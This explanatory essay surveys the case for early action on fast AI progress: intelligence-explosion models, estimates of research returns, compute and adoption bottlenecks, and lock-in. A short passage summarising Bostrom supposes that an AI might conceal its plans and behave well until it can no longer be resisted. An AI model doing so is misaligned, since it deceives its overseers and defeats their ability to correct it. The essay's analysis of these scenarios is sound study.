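# Fast and Irreversible Disruption from AI, and the Case for Acting Early

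## What does the argument for acting early on AI claim?

Supporters of acting early on artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI systems could quickly become much more capable, and that this could shift economic and military power in ways nobody could later undo. They want governments and companies to prepare before that happens. Supporters include academic computer scientists, philosophers and economists, as well as staff of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Opponents expect slower change and think that any lead in AI will erode. They also fear that rules written too soon will lock in mistakes.

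The argument has five premises:

1. AI capability may rise suddenly, over months or a few years.
2. That rise may quickly change who holds economic or military power.
3. Some of the results would be hard or impossible to reverse.
4. Those results may settle before the evidence about them is clear.
5. Some measures available now would improve the results at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that whoever can take those measures should take them now.

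The first four premises concern what may happen, so the argument depends on how probable they are. For illustration, suppose someone gives the sudden rise a probability of one half, and gives each of the next three premises one half if the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then 1/16, or about 6 per cent. Write *p* for that joint probability, *b* for the good a measure would do if the four premises hold, and *c* for its cost, which society bears whether they hold or not. The measure is better than doing nothing when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. A low-cost measure can pass this test at 6 per cent, while an expensive one needs a higher probability or a very large benefit.

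### Where the argument comes from

The idea of a sudden rise dates back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine as intelligent as a gifted person, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought "explosive" progress in science would follow, meaning far faster than ever before, and guessed 1978 as the date. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

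The term "intelligence explosion" came a few years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", so for him acting early meant building early. He defined the machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

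Half a century later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom placed more emphasis on power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. He argued that any attempt to stop an AI with such an advantage would fail. An AI without one might hide its plans until nobody could resist, so its good behaviour before then would prove little. The Oxford Martin School's page for the book (2014) compares the future position of humans to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people, but with one difference in our favour: "we get to make the first move".

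In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues applied the argument to current AI systems in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* These systems already do much of the research and development (R&D) inside AI companies. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, who work at two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the evidence for a coming explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. They still want governments to prepare in advance, because progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. The paper ends, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The window for action is the period in which a measure is still feasible and can still change the outcome.

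### The premises one at a time

An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term, is a sharp AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The nearest comparison outside AI is a nuclear chain reaction. Each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The reaction grows only if each split causes more than one further split on average. A feedback loop therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, for example, without causing one. Chan and colleagues say AI may be different because AI systems would do so much of the work of producing their own successors. The premise fails if important parts of that work resist automation, if good ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, or if a shortage of computing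 power or data slows the loop too much.

The argument is less urgent if AI advances gradually, but it still has some force, since industrialisation took generations and still shifted power between states. However, slow change gives people time to watch the effects and correct mistakes, which removes much of the support for the claim that outcomes will be settled before the evidence is clear.

The premise about power also depends on sudden change. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), from an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter about decisive strategic advantage, discusses an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. He found it more realistic that a team could gain such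 an advantage if one resource it held suddenly became far more valuable. If AI research capacity went quickly from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this was not too likely, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid changes.

Members of Grace's group disputed each of the possible historical examples of a decisive strategic advantage. A few hundred Spaniards under Cortés and Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, but epidemics and many local allies helped them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and one participant thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most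 of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Grace remarked that such a victory would have gone to a very large country, and hardly to any small group within it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to threaten destruction.

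The distribution of power may also stay the same even if AI capability increases suddenly. Chan and colleagues concede that AI systems that generally outperform people might not speed up technological progress much, since experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and companies must comply with regulation.

The argument for acting early also needs a result that will last and that could still come out differently. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, so that a different start could have led to a lastingly different end. For example, driving works on either side of the road, and early custom decided which side a country uses. A country can still switch, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved its traffic from the left to the right, after years of preparation and at considerable expense. Irreversibility comes in degrees. Sweden's old rule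 was only mildly irreversible, while nobody can undo the extinction of a species. Between these extremes are changes that people could undo in principle, but that would be too expensive or slow to undo in practice. A result can also be irreversible without being path dependent. The Sun, for instance, will one day make the Earth uninhabitable whatever people do this century.

Lock-in is a strong form of this. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) studies it for the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. Equal votes for states in the American Senate are an example. In 1787, delegates to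 the Constitutional Convention fought over whether states should have equal votes or votes in proportion to population. The Constitution then gave each state two senators, and it forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote without that state's consent. Either system could have won before that summer, but proportional votes have had very little chance since.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives this as the best available definition of lock-in, but cautions that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker path dependence. Under this definition, things can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner's system of government might go on changing a great deal, but its victory would still have narrowed the range of possible futures.

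One objection is that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. Civilisation has always been in flux, so we have little reason to expect the next change to last. Forethought replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in a slot. This shows that past flux doesn't guarantee future flux, but not that history has a stable state to settle into, which depends on whether AI would give people new ways to make their choices permanent. Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years, though they say explicitly that feasible does not mean likely. The case for acting early doesn't depend on such long timespans, because even if an arrangement lasted only fifty years, many of the people living under it would die before it ended.

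The fourth premise is that AI may give less warning than some other irreversible events, such as an asteroid strike, where astronomers might track the asteroid for decades before it hit. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the difficulty by imagining the last hundred years at ten times their actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides on his answer to Khrushchev in 20 minutes. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Because human thought would not speed up along with the technology, MacAskill offers a second version, in which the century brings its usual technological change but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

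The thought experiment assumes rapid change and explores how that would affect decisions, so it is not evidence that change will be rapid. Warnings might also arrive in time. AI systems could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before they do so in general, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would give society longer to respond. If warnings come too late, policymakers face an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching poor measures and waiting for proof risks acting after the harm.

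### What counts as acting early

The last premise depends on the measure, because "acting early" covers anything from collecting data to halting development. Among the milder measures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments run war games, write emergency plans, and require AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI systems. More intrusive proposals would place independent auditors inside the companies or have outsiders evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally. The strongest measures on their list are limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They do not propose a general halt. Some of MacAskill's proposals would instead support wider use of AI. He would keep access to advanced AI open to many parties and remove the bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard for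 governments to use it.

A person can therefore accept the first four premises in full, support the reporting rules and reject the limits on capability.

That choice depends partly on option value, which is the value of keeping a decision open until one knows more. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or wait a year for a survey. The dam will prove to be worth either 100 or −60, with equal chances. Building now is worth 20 on average. Waiting, and then building only if the survey is favourable, is worth 50, minus any losses from the delay. The chance to wait is therefore worth up to 30, because a flooded valley is hard to restore. Both sides in the dispute over AI can use this reasoning. Supporters of early action want to keep open the choices that an explosion would close, while their opponents point out that laws and agencies are also hard to undo. A reporting rule does well on either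 view because it produces information and commits society to little. A broad power to stop research is harder to justify this way, because delay has its own drawbacks and the power may outlast the reason for it.

The premise fails for any measure that would not work or would do more harm than good. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The premise also fails if people could do the same job better later, perhaps with help from more advanced AI. MacAskill accepts that such AI could solve some of the problems, but argues that others will arrive before that help is available, and that agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them starts before an explosion.

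### The opposing view

Critics of the argument think every step in it is doubtful. Research in most fields has needed more and more people to keep up the same rate of progress, and they see no good reason to expect AI research to be different. Laboratories, factories, courts and the habits of firms would slow the effects of even very capable AI, and rivals would copy it in the meantime. Some advances would favour defenders and make the balance of power more stable. Critics therefore expect that people will be able to correct course for a long time, and will know far more when they do than anyone does now. Whichever forecast is right, early rules delay medical and economic benefits, give governments powers they may abuse, and rest on guesses about a technology that keeps changing. Good's date of 1978 illustrates the problem, because anyone writing rules in the 1960s to prepare for his machine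 would have been planning for something that did not arrive, with no knowledge of how present systems work. These objections are strongest against measures that slow or restrict development, and much weaker against efforts to find out what is happening inside the companies.

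## How suddenly could AI capabilities advance?

The most discussed route to a sudden rise in capability is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better ones. Suppose a company has a system that can do its researchers' work. It runs many copies on the chips it already owns, and the copies look for better software, such as faster training methods, cleaner data or code that gets more out of each chip. The company uses their findings to build a system that is more capable or needs less computing power to run. The same chips can then run more capable copies, or more of them, to start the next round of research. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better system in its own research almost immediately. For this reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion that comes from software alone.

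The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ today. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. However, the calculation assumes a system that works at expert level and needs no more computing power than present ones, and it leaves no computing power for customers.

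This loop could slow down if problems get harder, some tasks are difficult to automate, computing power or data runs short, or some steps take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

### Do better researchers outrun harder problems?

Critics stress that research tends to need more and more people to keep up its pace, but an automated workforce might grow fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, efficiency gains at their current pace would multiply this workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

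They describe the contest between workforce and difficulty with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how additional labour affects the rate of progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. It stays steady when r is 1 and slows when r is below 1.

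In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training efficiency. The next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. This holds only if r stays at its starting value and nothing else slows progress.

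The time also depends on λ. An average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the more usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the calculation gives 23 months instead of 17.

A lower r makes a much larger difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the corresponding return for efficiency at 1.07. If λ is 1, the same formula then gives more than seven years and about 51 doublings to reach a tenfold pace, which would improve the software by a factor of about 10^15. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after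 full automation, though this range comes from assumed distributions, not measurement. A loop with r just above 1 can therefore sustain itself and still be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

We cannot tell from the data which of these cases holds. The 90 per cent intervals for Ho and Whitfill's three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Tadepalli's 95 per cent interval, from 0.45 to 2.52, also includes such values. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get a return of exactly 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They had to guess how AI companies divide their research spending between people and computing power, because the companies do not publish the split.

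Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize". They measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. Existing estimates also measure efficiency in training, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on efficiency in running a finished model. The historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and if some software advances were possible only because of that growth, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which suggests a higher r. Economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe a workforce that multiplies within months.

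### Computing power and data

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. A growing workforce can keep making progress on a fixed number of chips if careful thought can replace some of the experiments. But if every promising idea needs its own large experiment, most of the new researchers will be waiting for computer time.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how readily companies substitute computing power for employees. They could estimate this because computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity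 is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole process.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on how they measure computing resources. Using raw computing power, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow the loop to continue. When they count only experiments nearly the same size as a company's largest models, which became more expensive as models grew, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they can also run more experiments. For any elasticity below 1, an explosion in their model would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly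 implausible.

They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no direct data on research computing. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change, but if it varied much over the years, both results may be wrong. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.

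Even if there is a real bottleneck, progress might accelerate a lot before reaching it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. That ceiling is well above the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. With an elasticity near zero, the ceiling would be close to today's pace.

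Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that algorithmic improvements have done this in the past, and argues that the trend could continue. But if useful experiments have to match the largest models in size, greater efficiency doesn't solve the problem. The same gains also make the largest models more powerful, so a company can still run only as many full-size experiments as before.

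Some advances work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to use them. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would then level off however good the algorithms became. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have developed methods for large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing, and might find different methods if that growth stopped.

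Chan and colleagues also expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems can practise on problems they generate themselves, because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research is similar, since an AI system can change some code, run it and measure the result. Biology, by contrast, often needs slow and expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a rapid advance in easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a rapid advance in all skills at once. AI systems might become extremely good at improving benchmark scores while making little progress in work where success is hard to measure.

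### Tasks that resist automation

If AI made half of a research project instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the project would take half as long, however capable the AI was. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to have "growth spurts" for this reason. Progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows because the other parts have not kept up. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

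Tadepalli's model accounts for this problem by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power. Older models combine the two, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean some number of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

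In the model, human researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. These figures follow from Tadepalli's formula and the paper's value of 0.61 for how easily one task can substitute for another. Much of the potential speed-up therefore comes late, as AI takes over the last tasks.

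An explosion needs returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency, because high returns on one cannot make up for low returns on the other. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. When the paper simulates the model many times with values drawn from the uncertain ranges, 49 per cent of the runs end in an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of them. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth end in an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

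The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so its 49 per cent figure is not a real-world forecast. A shortage of computing power for either could stop some of the explosions the model counts. The model also assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks at a constant proportional rate, but nobody has yet observed AI taking over the hardest ones.

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) studies software and hardware together. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that automating both fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth even though some tasks remain bottlenecked. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to several connected loops. For example, better AI earns money that pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Feedback loops that are each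 too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. However, the loops that pass through the wider economy would be slower than a loop inside one company, and there is little data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

### Training runs and other slow steps

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes its generation time, and argues that earlier work on intelligence explosions has neglected it. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so for any r above 1 it predicts infinite software quality on a definite date. Ord shows that this is impossible if the generation time has a minimum, because only a limited number of generations then fit into any period, and each adds a limited amount.

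Reaching infinity would require the generations to keep getting shorter. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs might take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed at which the AIs worked. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Real computers could not do this, because making and installing a new chip takes time even with perfect plans.

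Fast AI progress is a reason to worry even if that progress has limits. Ord thinks the growth rate might climb as machines replace people in AI development, settle at a much higher level once the time between AI generations stops falling, and finally decline as the software approaches its limits. He notes that progress at ten times today's rate would bring a decade of advances each year, along with many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

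Slow steps also weaken the 17-month calculation, in which the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. A company that had to train a new model from scratch for every doubling could not keep to that timetable. It would need several doublings from one training run, or improvements to an existing model. Chan and colleagues mention more efficient training and repeated improvement of the same model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far these methods can go. Ord doubts that the fastest loops can produce large gains on their own. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

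### The record so far

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to the company, the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

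None of these figures measures the speed of progress, because AI can write most of the code while people still spend their time deciding what to build, checking results and waiting for experiments. Estimates of the effect on productivity are lower. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

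METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent pace continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research tasks that take a person several months.

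This extrapolation goes far beyond what METR has tested. Ord points out that METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours and that METR advises against using them to estimate longer horizons. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. An AI that never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test would have an infinite horizon, but it could still be bad at learning from experience or finding original ideas. A steep rise in the horizon may therefore show only that AI has become very reliable at one kind of work. The same doubts apply to Tadepalli's high estimate for capability, which relies on METR's figures.

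The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress looks much steadier on this scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher than its direct predecessor, but 16 points higher than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Across models, a tenfold increase in training computation has added about 15 points.

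The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as Ord shows with chess. If a program's rating rises by the same amount each year, its progress is linear on the rating scale, but its odds of beating a given opponent multiply by the same factor each year, which is exponential growth. Neither scale is obviously the correct one, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence for or against an approaching explosion in capabilities.

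Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch index to test more directly whether the loop can sustain itself, which requires the product of its three links to exceed 1. The first link, from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, is proportional, with a value of about 1. The second, from efficiency to the index, has a value of about 6.5. The third is the gain in research productivity from each additional index point, which must be above about 15 per cent for the product to exceed 1.

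They then compare this with Anthropic's experience. Even if its staff did become four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was only about 9 per cent per point. At the 15 per cent needed for the loop to sustain itself, they would have become more than nine times as productive. On the available figures, the loop was therefore too weak over this period. However, an average over many models may hide a stronger effect in the latest ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Neither group has the data to say when AI will cross it.

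Forecasts of rapid AI progress vary. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Professional forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark was forecasting a different event, since an AI could build its successor without speeding up progress much.

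### How steady progress can have sudden effects

An AI can become useful or dangerous quickly even if its capability improves at a steady rate. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that makes a mistake on 4 per cent of the steps will complete the task less than 2 per cent of the time. Halving its error rate to 2 per cent raises its success rate to 13 per cent. A second halving raises it to 37 per cent, and two more raise it to 78 per cent. The error rate falls by the same proportion each time, but the AI goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

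People's decisions can make the change more abrupt. A manager who has to check every result may save no time by using an AI that fails on two tasks out of three. Once failures are rare enough that spot checks are sufficient, the manager may give the AI the whole job. Many companies with similar costs may reach this point within a few months of each other. Coding may be an example. A study of experienced programmers found that AI tools from early 2025 made them less productive, but a little over a year later AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. The capability index rose over this period without a large jump.

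The same reasoning applies to harmful abilities. If an attack on a computer network needs many steps in a row, an AI may fail at nearly every attempt for years and then start to succeed often. The final results alone give little warning of this change, but someone who measures the error rate at each step could see it coming, provided that the test includes the steps that matter and the AI performs as well as it can.

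Crossing a threshold does not always cause an upheaval. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that within a few years AI will succeed 95 per cent of the time at many tasks where it used to succeed only 1 to 5 per cent of the time, and that some of the new uses will surprise people. But it does not expect AI to transform whole fields, because even an excellent programmer has to work within the limits of existing software. A loop that has only just passed the threshold at r = 1 would also speed up so slowly that for months or years its progress might look much like the steady growth before it.

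## How fast would advanced AI change the economy, and would the change last?

An AI system that can do a job doesn't affect the economy until someone uses it for that job. The speed of economic change therefore depends on how fast three things happen. The first is invention, the making of more capable AI systems. A company can sometimes improve a system within weeks. The second is adoption, in which people and firms start using a system and rearrange their work around it. The third is building the power stations, factories and machines that AI needs to do much outside a computer. A large power station can take ten years to build. The software feedback loop in AI research would speed up invention directly, but forecasters disagree about whether it would also speed up adoption and building.

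### Why adoption could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over several decades. Even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, they argue, someone would still have to turn each method into a product, users would have to learn what it is good for, and firms and laws would have to change before the large gains arrived.

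These steps take longest where mistakes can hurt people. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to foresee how a more complex model will behave in use.

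Products also have to improve through use, and safety limits how fast that can happen. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any person after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved similarly, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unready cars in traffic.

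Adoption can be slow even where the risks are low. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms had to find the best arrangement by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, and each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to other tasks as automation makes the old ones cheap, so they doubt that AI will take over most work at any single moment.

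Unlike a motor, a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory itself by interviewing the staff, writing down what they know and planning the new layout. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to arguments of this kind by saying that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a better design cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

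Change can also be fast in particular areas even when it is slow on average. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Copied workers and robot factories

Companies could copy AI workers for other jobs, as they could for research. If AI could do every job that requires only a computer, the supply of labour for those jobs would depend on chips and electricity. Physical work would then be the main constraint on growth.

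Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* describes how AI might remove this constraint in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson gives the example of AI showing workers in a German factory how to build robots with the machines they already have. The essay estimates that this stage could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, which would take about a century at the recent pace of one doubling about every 30 years. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. The third stage, manufacturing with atomic precision, is much more speculative.

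Robots would create a feedback loop that is largely missing from today's economy. A country can currently spend its output on more machines but not on more workers, so at some point there is nobody to run the extra machines. If robots can do the work of people, more output can buy more labour, which produces more output.

The speed of this loop depends on how long robots and factories take to double in number. Davidson has estimated about one year, starting from AGI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A robot industry that started at $1 trillion would take nearly nine years to reach that size with yearly doublings, but only nine weeks with weekly ones. Both doubling times are guesses, because nobody has yet built a factory that makes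 all its own parts and materials.

The slowest essential input would limit how fast the economy could change. If the number of robots could double in a year but new mines and power lines took five years to build, the robots would soon run short of metal or electricity. Davidson and MacAskill count natural resources among the limits. Permits and safety tests would also take time, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

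The argument that AI will change the economy slowly is most convincing for existing organisations, which have to change the habits of their staff and customers. A new robot factory on empty land has no old way of working to replace, so the history of electrification is less relevant to it. The factory would still need suppliers, power and permission to build.

### What the data show so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The question originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services. On that measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. It then stayed between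 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Larger firms use AI more. The bureau reported that 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on a more detailed survey that ended in January 2026, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, but that those firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent did so in three or fewer business functions.

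Surveys of other groups give much higher figures. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census figure of 18 per cent of firms with a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some employees may use chatbots that their employers do not count. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses and found that 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These businesses had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, and owners who join such a programme are probably more open to new tools than most.

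Supporters of the fast case can point to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons don't account for how much people use the technology, or for the fact that computers were expensive while chatbots can be free. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

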